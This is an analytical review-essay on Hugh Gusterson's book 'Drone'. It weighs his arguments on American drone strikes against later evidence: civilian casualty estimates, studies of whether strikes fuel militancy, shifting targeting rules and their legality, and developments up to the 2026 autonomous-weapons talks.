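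Zabet Amanullah was an Afghan politician who had fought the Soviets and refused to join the Taliban. An American database listed his SIM card as belonging to Mohammed Amin, a senior Taliban figure. Amanullah gave his own name on the phone, held rallies, appeared in the newspapers and rang district police chiefs every day to tell them where he was going. Analysts decided that "Zabet Amanullah" was Amin's alias, and American aircraft killed him while he was campaigning. Gusterson says Amin was on a list for signature strikes, but this must be a slip, because the list was of named people. Jacobsen's review, *Hugh Gusterson, Drone*, mentions F-16s as well as Predators. The case, like that of the 2010 convoy in Uruzgan, is better evidence about how Americans chose targets than about drones.

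This kind of error happened repeatedly. The human rights group Reprieve found 41 men whom press reports had named as killed in more than one strike. On average, each was reported killed more than three times, and other people presumably died in the earlier attempts.

The target lists also grew. General Bantz John Craddock, NATO's supreme commander, ordered attacks on Afghan drug dealers whether or not they had proven links to the Taliban. German officials protested in secret that the order broke the laws of war. American strikes on alleged drug boats have since revived the idea of treating drug dealers as military targets. In Pakistan, the CIA agreed to kill some of the government's enemies in return for access to the country's airspace.

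Gusterson calls this process *ethical slippage*, meaning the widening gap between the official account of careful targeting and actual practice. The term suggests that targeting was strict at first, but his own evidence does not show this in Pakistan. The first American drone strike there, in June 2004, killed Nek Mohammad, a tribal leader whom the CIA regarded as mainly Pakistan's problem, along with two boys and several other people. Targeting became looser still with signature strikes. These had already begun when officials described the targeting as strict in the four speeches, from 2010 to 2013, that Gusterson uses for the official account.

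Gusterson gives two causes. The first, which he takes from the reporter Mark Mazzetti, is bureaucratic. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general warned that officers might be prosecuted for torturing prisoners, and killing suspects from the air began to look cleaner than interrogating them. The second is a spiral in which strikes create new insurgents, which prolongs the campaign, and officials respond by adding targets and relaxing the rules.

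### Counting the dead in Pakistan

Nobody has a reliable total of civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan. Army checkpoints kept outsiders away from the tribal areas, and residents feared that the Taliban would kill them for talking. Because women lived in seclusion, men might not know which women had died next door. Some bodies were in too many pieces to count. Militants wore no uniforms, which made them hard to distinguish from civilians, and they exaggerated civilian deaths for propaganda.

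Gusterson compares three running tallies of deaths from the strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London organisation critical of the strikes, relied more on local journalists and witnesses. The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave more weight to the two governments. The *Long War Journal*, which has close ties to the US military, assumed that victims were militants unless there was clear proof otherwise. Gusterson also cites Ben Emmerson, a United Nations investigator, for an estimate of 400 to 600 civilian deaths. According to Airwars, the lower figure came from Pakistani officials, who told Emmerson that at least 2,200 people had died, including at least 400 civilians.

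| Source | Civilians killed | Total killed | Civilian share in the book | Share with low matched to low and high to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 416–959 | 2,438–3,942 | 10–40% | 17.1% and 24.3% |
| New America Foundation | 258–307 | 2,227–3,612 | 7–14% | 11.6% and 8.5% |
| *Long War Journal* | 156 | 2,903 | not given | 5.4% |
| Pakistani officials | at least 400 | at least 2,200 | not given | 18.2% |

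The book's "10 to 40 percent" comes from dividing the Bureau's lowest civilian count by its highest total, and its highest civilian count by its lowest total. These are outer limits, and the upper one is implausible because it would be right only if every disputed civilian death were real and every other disputed death were not. Dividing the low count by the low total and the high count by the high total gives about 17 and 24 percent. The New America range has the same problem. After correction, the Bureau's share is still one and a half to three times New America's, and both are far above zero.

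Gusterson concludes that civilian deaths were considerably more numerous than American leaders had admitted (p. 90). Even the managing editor of the *Long War Journal* called the CIA's claim of a year without civilian deaths absurd. Jacobsen's review says that Gusterson finds the highest estimates the most credible, but in the book that is the view of the Stanford and New York University law schools, not his own. Their researchers drew on 130 interviews for a joint report.

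On July 1, 2016, after the book had come out, the Obama administration published its own count of deaths from 473 strikes outside recognised war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015. The Director of National Intelligence reported 2,372 to 2,581 dead combatants and 64 to 116 dead civilians, so civilians made up about 3 to 4 percent of the dead. The Bureau counted 380 to 801 dead civilians for the same period and places. The government's figures cannot go in the table because they leave out the Bush years and combine Pakistan with other countries. The government denied that it automatically classed all men of military age as combatants, but it gave no breakdown by strike, so nobody could check its figures against the Bureau's cases. A few weeks later, Gusterson told Ash that the media he read could not report the government's count "with a straight face".

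### Do strikes weaken militants or recruit them?

On page 111 Gusterson states without qualification that drone strikes help to recruit insurgents, and he has some suggestive cases. Three attackers, including the man who tried to blow up a car in Times Square, said that drone strikes had motivated them. Gregory Johnsen, an expert on Yemen, described how al Qaeda lost public sympathy there by attacking a hospital, for which it apologised. Days later the United States lost the sympathy it had gained when an American drone hit a wedding convoy, for which it did not apologise.

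Gusterson's only statistics for the spiral come from Rex Rivolo, a Pentagon analyst who studied 200 cases from 2007. Rivolo found that bomb attacks near an eliminated commander's base rose by 40 percent in the next thirty days. Gusterson presents this as a test of what "the apostles of drone strikes" would predict, but he does not say that the 200 cases were drone strikes, and there is no sign that they were. He took the study from the journalist Andrew Cockburn, and he told Ash that being fair, balanced and objective was not among Cockburn's strong suits. In The Nation's *‘Targeted Killings’ Are a Drug Dealer’s Best Friend*, Cockburn describes the 200 as local insurgent leaders killed or captured in Iraq between June and October 2007, and does not mention drones as the means. Capturing a leader leaves the same vacancy as killing him, so the study may well be evidence about the effects of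 removing leaders, but it cannot show whether drones make matters worse than raids or arrests.

Research on Pakistan has reached conflicting conclusions. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi compared the seven districts of the tribal areas week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. Militant violence had already risen sharply before the drone campaign escalated, so simply comparing the two trends would be misleading. They argued that weather, the supply of drones and officials' work schedules made the exact week of a strike close to random, and they adjusted for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all of them.

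They found fewer militant attacks, and fewer deaths and injuries, in weeks with a strike. The size of the effect is unclear. They put the fall in attacks at about five percentage points, but they also report an average of 0.88 attacks per district per week, against 0.68 in weeks with a strike, a drop of nearly a quarter. They found no sign that militants moved their attacks nearby instead. But they could not measure recruitment, and their results do not show that the drop lasted beyond the week.

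In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore also attribute a fall in insurgent violence to an American drone programme, and argue that the damage from the missiles cannot account for all of it. Fear might explain the rest, since insurgents who expected an attack moved less, communicated less and trusted one another less. This complicates Gusterson's view that the militants' countermeasures limited the power of drones, because hiding may have deprived militants of much of their ability to fight.

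Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, studied what happens after a drone strike kills the leader it targeted. According to Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*, she collected accounts of about 379 strikes between 2004 and 2015, of which 137 targeted an individual leader. If chance determines whether the missile hits him, groups whose leader survived are a fair comparison for groups whose leader was killed. She found that groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when attacks were between 47.7 and 70.3 percent higher.

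Rigterink's finding conflicts less with the studies that favour drones than it seems to. Near misses frighten militants too, so comparing hits with misses removes most of the effect of fear and isolates the effect of losing the leader. Drones overhead could suppress attacks for a week, while a leader's death loosens control over his followers and increases attacks for months. Johnston and Sarbahi found fewer attacks in weeks when a leader died, but their result covers only those weeks. Rigterink's study is much better evidence for Gusterson's argument than Rivolo's, although it concerns the killing of leaders rather than grief and anger over dead civilians.

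Mahmood and Jetter (2019) used wind to test whether 420 drone strikes between 2006 and 2016 affected terrorism in Pakistan, reasoning that wind affects when drones strike. Their results suggest that the strikes encouraged terrorism. The method fails if wind also affects when militants attack.

Shah (2018), in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, most directly challenged the claim that drone strikes help militants recruit. He interviewed people from North Waziristan, the most heavily bombed district, and concluded that strikes had little effect on recruitment there or internationally. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Coming Drone Blowback*, a hostile response, reports that 79 percent of his 147 interviewees supported the strikes, and that locals were said to prefer drones to the Pakistani army's offensives, which did more damage. Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, called Shah's article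 a welcome change in a debate that had produced more argument than understanding, but Tahir and Ahmad rejected its basic assumptions.

Shah's interviews are good evidence against the idea that everyone living under drones hated them. They are weaker evidence about recruitment, because a militant group needs only a few angry young men, and 147 interviews could easily miss them. Soon after publication, Gusterson told Ash he doubted whether anyone could calculate the net effect. That doubt fits this research better than his certainty on page 111 does.

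### The rules after 2010

Gusterson does not think slippage is irreversible. By Johnston and Sarbahi's figures, American strikes in Pakistan fell from 122 in 2010 to 48 in 2012, and civilian deaths fell with them. Three events in 2011 had damaged relations with Pakistan: a CIA officer shot two men dead in Lahore, a drone strike killed dozens of tribal elders who had met to settle a dispute, and American commandos killed Osama bin Laden without Pakistan's permission. The American ambassador warned Washington, and the White House slowed the strikes. The CIA also began to target cars more often than houses, and the newer Reaper could carry smaller weapons. Part of the improvement was therefore technical. An opponent of drone essentialism can accept that, but it means better rules alone do not explain the fall in deaths.

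In May 2013 Obama announced that strikes outside war zones would require "near certainty" that no civilian would be hurt. In January 2015, after hours of surveillance, a drone destroyed a compound in Pakistan. The CIA believed four people were inside, but there were six, including two hostages, an American and an Italian. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that Obama had secretly exempted the CIA's campaign in Pakistan from part of the 2013 rules. This gap between stated rules and practice is as clear as any in the book.

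Donald Trump replaced Obama's rules in 2017. The new rules no longer required a target to pose an imminent threat to Americans, and they gave commanders more freedom to strike without White House approval. They still normally required "near certainty" that civilians would not be harmed but allowed exceptions, a detail that became public only in 2021. Joe Biden's 2022 policy brought back tighter limits and presidential approval for targets. In February 2025 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, loosened the limits again.

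The purpose of drone strikes was also changing, according to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023), because the United States had come to focus on threats to its own interests and left partner forces to defeat local al Qaeda and Islamic State branches.

The standard for killing changed four times while the Reaper remained in service, which supports the idea of a sociotechnical ensemble. The history fits the spiral less well. Gusterson expected rules to loosen when a campaign was failing, but the big changes in 2017, 2022 and 2025 all came under a new president. Public reporting of civilian deaths also changed between presidents. Obama ordered an annual count in 2016, and Trump cancelled it in 2019. Congress still required the Pentagon to report the civilians it killed, but the CIA no longer had to contribute to a public total. Most of Gusterson's evidence of slippage came from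 the CIA's campaign in Pakistan.

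## Whether drone strikes are war, and who can use drones

In chapter 5, Gusterson asks whether the United States had any right to carry out its drone strikes outside recognised war zones. He takes the government's case from four speeches, by Obama, John Brennan, Attorney General Eric Holder and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser.

### The government's legal case

For authority under American law, the officials relied on the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks. It lets the president use force against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or who harboured those who did. It mentions no country, so Holder argued that it covered al Qaeda wherever the group went.

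Under international law, they relied on self-defence, which allows a state to act against an imminent attack without waiting for the United Nations. A state may also strike inside another country with that country's consent. Holder added that the United States did not need consent if the country was "unable or unwilling" to deal with the threat.

The hardest case was that of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric who recruited for al Qaeda in Yemen. A drone crew deliberately killed him in September 2011. Officials said he had also begun to plan attacks, but they published no evidence. Holder maintained that the Constitution guarantees "due process, not judicial process". The law professor David Cole pointed out that the strike came fifteen months after the legal memo that authorised the killing, a long time for a threat to remain imminent.

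In a leaked memo, the Justice Department argued that officials did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future to call a threat imminent, because al Qaeda's leaders were continually plotting. The traditional test, from a case in 1842, requires a threat that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". Under the memo's interpretation, a senior member of al Qaeda is an imminent threat for as long as he belongs to the group, so requiring imminence hardly restricts anything.

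### The objections

Three UN special rapporteurs, who are independent human rights experts, wrote reports criticising the strikes. Philip Alston, Christof Heyns and Ben Emmerson argued that a state can be at war only with an organised armed group, which needs a common command and joint planning. Even then, they said, the state may kill members of the group at any time only if they fight for it continuously. The rapporteurs doubted that the scattered groups using al Qaeda's name formed a single organisation. Alston thought some were just a few individuals who took "inspiration" from it. Such people might well be criminals, but a state must try to capture criminals, which a drone cannot do.

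They also questioned Pakistan's consent. Gusterson thinks there is good reason to believe that its government privately approved strikes it condemned in public. But both houses of Pakistan's parliament voted in 2012 to demand an end to the strikes, and Emmerson concluded that they violated the country's sovereignty unless self-defence justified them. The argument about consent is weaker than the one about armed groups, because a government normally speaks for its country in foreign affairs even when parliament disagrees.

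David Deptula, an air force general, told Chris Woods that confining force to a defined battle area was an "anachronistic construct", since America's enemies ignore such boundaries. Gusterson replies that the administration never made this argument. It claimed that its strikes complied with existing law. Deptula's point is a reason to change the law, but it does not justify strikes that the present law forbids.

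Gusterson also accuses the administration of taking inconsistent positions on the War Powers Act of 1973, which requires a president to get Congress's approval for combat that lasts more than sixty days. The administration claimed that its strikes were not war, and that Congress had authorised them in 2001 even if they were. He cites Libya in 2011 as an example of the first claim. The White House said the bombing there did not amount to "hostilities" because it involved no ground troops or sustained exchanges of fire. Jack Goldsmith, a Justice Department lawyer under Bush, objected that this would let a president fight with drones and missiles for as long as he liked.

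Goldsmith's objection is sound, but the contradiction is smaller than Gusterson suggests, because the two arguments mostly applied to different countries. Gusterson says the administration also used the 2001 authorisation for Libya, but its legal opinion on Libya relied on the president's own constitutional powers.

### Killing without mutual risk

Gusterson thinks both sides in this debate assume that war has settled rules, and disagree only about whether the United States broke them (pp. 142–147). In his view, nuclear weapons, strategic bombing, landmines, death squads and guerrilla movements had already blurred the lines between battlefield and home, and between soldier and civilian. He thinks drones sped up this process, while the lawyers' talk of carefully distinguishing soldiers from civilians made the old categories look intact.

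Drones also removed mutual risk. The anthropologist Talal Asad says war is conventionally understood as an activity in which "human dying and killing are exchanged". The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called it a duel on a larger scale. In *The Body in Pain*, Elaine Scarry contrasts war, in which each side tries to injure the other more than it is injured itself, with torture, in which only one side can inflict pain. Gusterson infers that "drone warfare" is a contradiction in terms by her definition.

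Gusterson considers Chamayou's alternatives, which include slaughter, hunting and state terrorism, but does not settle on a name. He remarks that if another state planted a car bomb in the United States to kill an opponent, people would readily call it terrorism, even if nobody else was hurt.

A definition that requires mutual risk excludes too much. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone to enemy fire, and few people would deny that this was a war. Clausewitz goes on to define war as the use of force to make an opponent do one's will, which requires two opposing sides but not equal danger. Although each drone strike endangered only one side, the conflict as a whole endangered both, as al Qaeda's suicide bombing of CIA officers in Afghanistan showed.

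Gusterson made a better argument to Ash. Yemen might have two or three strikes in a week and then none for several weeks, so it was unclear whether the country was at war or at peace. Heyns similarly feared long, low-level campaigns with few limits in space or time. Killing that is lawful in war is supposed to become murder again when the war ends, and a campaign with no recognisable end removes that protection. This objection would apply even if the drone crews were in danger.

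### Does safety make force more tempting?

*Moral hazard* is the temptation to take more risks when someone else would suffer the consequences. Insurers first used the term, for example to describe people who drive more recklessly once their car is insured. Gusterson follows the philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps in applying it to drones. They start from Immanuel Kant's argument in "Towards Perpetual Peace" that a king can declare war without giving up any of the pleasures of his table, whereas citizens who must pay for a war and fight in it will hesitate. Kaag and Kreps argue that drones remove that hesitation. If no citizens are at risk, leaders have less need to explain a war or ask permission for it.

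Gusterson adds that people in democracies sometimes want war, as the British did over the Falklands in 1982. But he thinks drones lower the threshold for military action by making it cheap. He cites polls in which over 60 percent of Americans supported drone strikes abroad, while the public in almost every other country disapproved. He also told Ash that protests at American drone bases drew only a couple of dozen people.

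The polls are weak evidence, because people who support a drone strike might support the same strike by a crewed jet. A survey experiment could test this by asking comparable groups about the same mission carried out by drones, jets or ground troops. Only the comparison with jets would show how much drones add to public support, because jets had already removed most of the risk to Americans, as the Kosovo war showed.

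What a drone strike replaces also matters. Obama argued that the alternatives were invasions and less precise bombing, both of which would kill more civilians. If so, making force easier to use may save lives. But the United States was never likely to invade Yemen, where the realistic alternatives included a raid, a cruise missile or doing nothing. Drones probably led to some killing there that would not otherwise have happened, though nobody can say how much.

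Concerns other than American deaths also restrain presidents. Obama slowed the strikes on Pakistan for diplomatic reasons, and Britain long kept its armed drones to recognised war zones. Presidents also start wars that put American crews at risk. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and the 81 American planes and drones lost or damaged by October included crewed aircraft, according to DeCamp's *Report Details 81 US Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (2026). Moral hazard is therefore plausibly one influence on small interventions, but it does not explain the Iran war, the largest recent intervention.

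### Is the drone "inherently colonialist"?

Gusterson ends Chapter 5 by calling the drone "an inherently colonialist technology" (p. 149). He reasons that it needs a communications network that only the most advanced industrial societies have, and that it is too vulnerable to use outside the least militarily developed countries, so only strong states can use it, and only against weak ones. He points out that the United States would never use a drone to kill someone in France or Russia, and that doing so in Yemen marks Yemen as a country without full rights to its own territory.

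The first premise was true of the Predator and the Reaper, which crews in Nevada flew by satellite, but it is false of drones whose crews are nearby. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan destroyed Armenian tanks, artillery and air defences with the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, which a crew can control by radio from a ground station, and with Israeli-made drones that dive into their targets.

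Much smaller drones dominate the fighting in Ukraine, where both the invader and the country resisting it use them. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone into a soldier or vehicle a few miles away. Such a drone can cost a few hundred dollars and needs no satellite. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in June 2024, and Russia did the same in November 2025.

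The second premise is half right. The Reaper is easy to shoot down, but Yemen was one of Gusterson's examples of a country that could not do it. Gambrell's *Another MQ-9 Reaper drone goes down in Yemen* (2024) reported what was possibly the third loss there in a month. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country's north, brought down more the next year. DeCamp's *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (2026) reports that the United States lost more than 20 Reapers in the campaigns against the Houthis in 2024 and 2025, and at least 45, about a quarter of its fleet, in the war with Iran. TechRadar's *$1.3 billion lost as 45 US MQ-9 Reaper drones were decimated* reports that Iran used relatively cheap air defences. Iran may not have shot all of them down, since the count of 81 aircraft includes some hit at American bases.

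The United States kept sending Reapers over Iran, although Gusterson had thought this vulnerability would keep drones away from such enemies. It could do so because losing a Reaper costs about $29 million, by TechRadar's figures, and no crew die. Gusterson's own argument about moral hazard might have led him to expect this.

The conclusion about strong and weak states does not hold for drones in general. The Islamic State, the Houthis and Mexican cartels have all used them in attacks. In July 2025 the American military presented LUCAS, a $35,000 attack drone based on technology copied from Iran's Shahed 136. In Haiti, one of the poorest countries in the Americas, Human Rights Watch reported that drones carrying explosives killed more than 1,200 people between March 2025 and January 2026, including 43 adult civilians and 17 children. The Haitian authorities were using the drones against gangs,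 reportedly with help from an American private military company, so foreign power still played some part.

A narrower claim survives. A state that wants to watch a distant country for months and kill people there without sending troops still needs bases, long-range communications and a target that cannot shoot back effectively. The American strikes in Somalia, which continue, fit this description. Whether to call them colonial is a political judgement, but "inherently" attributes the colonial relationship to the aircraft. Gusterson attacks this mistake, drone essentialism, in chapter 4, where he writes that technologies "never have a single frozen or ideal form". He also contradicts the claim three pages later, when he imagines Nigeria, Pakistan and the drug cartels with armed drones.

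### The two futures

The book's conclusion describes two futures. In the first, drones spread and the rules for using them loosen; in the second, law controls them. Gusterson thought most readers would prefer the second, but he considered the first more likely.

| What Gusterson imagined | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Middle-ranking states use armed drones | Happened: Turkey, Nigeria, Pakistan and others have used them |
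| Drones lead to fighting between India and Pakistan | Partly: both used them in May 2025, but a shooting attack in Kashmir began the crisis |
| Cartels obtain tiny assassination drones | Partly: Mexican cartels drop bombs from ordinary small drones |
| The United States kills drug traffickers as enemies | Happened, at sea, from September 2025 |
| Insect-sized drones recognise a face and kill without approval | Not as described, though some larger drones have reportedly chosen their own targets |
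| A treaty keeps a human in every decision to kill | Has not happened |
| International law bans targeted killing by drone outside war zones | Has not happened |

Gusterson deserves only moderate credit for foreseeing the spread of drones to other states, because it had begun before he finished the book. Pakistan carried out its first strike with its own drone in September 2015. He expected middle-ranking countries to rent satellite links from China or American companies, but many bought or built drones that did not need them. This made the spread faster and harder to control than he imagined.

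Gusterson was most strikingly right about strikes on traffickers. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes the 73rd disclosed attack, on November 30, and reports the Associated Press's count of at least 246 dead since September 2025. The military did not give the names or nationalities of the six dead, and the Associated Press reported that the administration had offered little evidence that the people it killed were "narcoterrorists". The campaign may have slowed, since CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) had already counted 69 strikes by September 2026.

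The legal argument for these strikes is weaker than Obama's. His officials could at least point to an authorisation from Congress and to a group that had attacked the United States. Donald Trump's administration says the country is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Gusterson had treated it as obvious that a cartel's attack on an American embassy would not be a reason for war, because nobody would regard a cartel as a military force (p. 136). In late 2025 the administration also told Congress that the War Powers Act did not apply, since the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. The White House made a similar argument about Libya, and Goldsmith's objection applies here too. But a crewed aircraft can destroy a small boat as safely as a drone can, so the strikes are better evidence of loosening rules than of anything specific to drones.

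### Why Gusterson opposed a ban

Some activists wanted to ban armed drones as most countries had banned landmines, and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, suggested a treaty that would allow drones only for surveillance. Gusterson disagreed (pp. 156–157). An unarmed drone can point a laser at a target for a crewed plane to bomb, which makes it hard to say whether the drone is a weapon. He saw no reason to forbid an aircraft just because its pilot sits on the ground. He also thought it perverse to let armies attack Afghans with F-16s and artillery but not with drones, which he called "more likely to spare innocent civilians".

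That last phrase is stronger than Gusterson's own evidence supports. Larry Lewis's study of Afghanistan, which Gusterson cites in chapter 4, suggested the opposite. Gusterson's argument against a ban depends only on the weaker claim that drones can be used more carefully.

Gusterson took his position from Koh, who had said that objecting to drone technology made as little sense as objecting to spears or catapults, and that what mattered was whether the use was lawful. Gusterson wanted the law to confine drones, like any other air power, to recognised war zones. Elsewhere, killing someone with a Hellfire missile would be as illegal as walking up and shooting him in the head. He expected no help from Washington, since even Obama, who had taught constitutional law, had liked the strikes too much to give them up. He thought the pressure might come from other governments and campaigners, from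 the World Court, or from a foreign court that ordered an American official's arrest. Failing that, American commanders might decide that the strikes did not work.

The boat strikes expose a weakness in this proposal. A rule about recognised war zones depends on who recognises them, and a government that can declare itself in armed conflict with smugglers can treat any place it finds them as a war zone. The rule would need an outside judge, which is presumably why the better future Gusterson imagines includes an international court that can review the video and discussions behind a strike.

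That future also includes a treaty banning machines from deciding on their own to kill. Negotiators in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Halfway through the convention's conference in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

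The conference ended on November 21 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three the text no longer included the word "negotiate" or the prohibitions. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, also blames the United States for weakening earlier drafts. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

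Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in some conflicts, though not widely. Løvold now wants willing states to pursue a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines and cluster bombs. Gusterson thought this was the most likely route for drones, but the United States has joined neither of those treaties. A ban on autonomous weapons would also not cover the strikes in his book, because a human crew decided to fire each missile.
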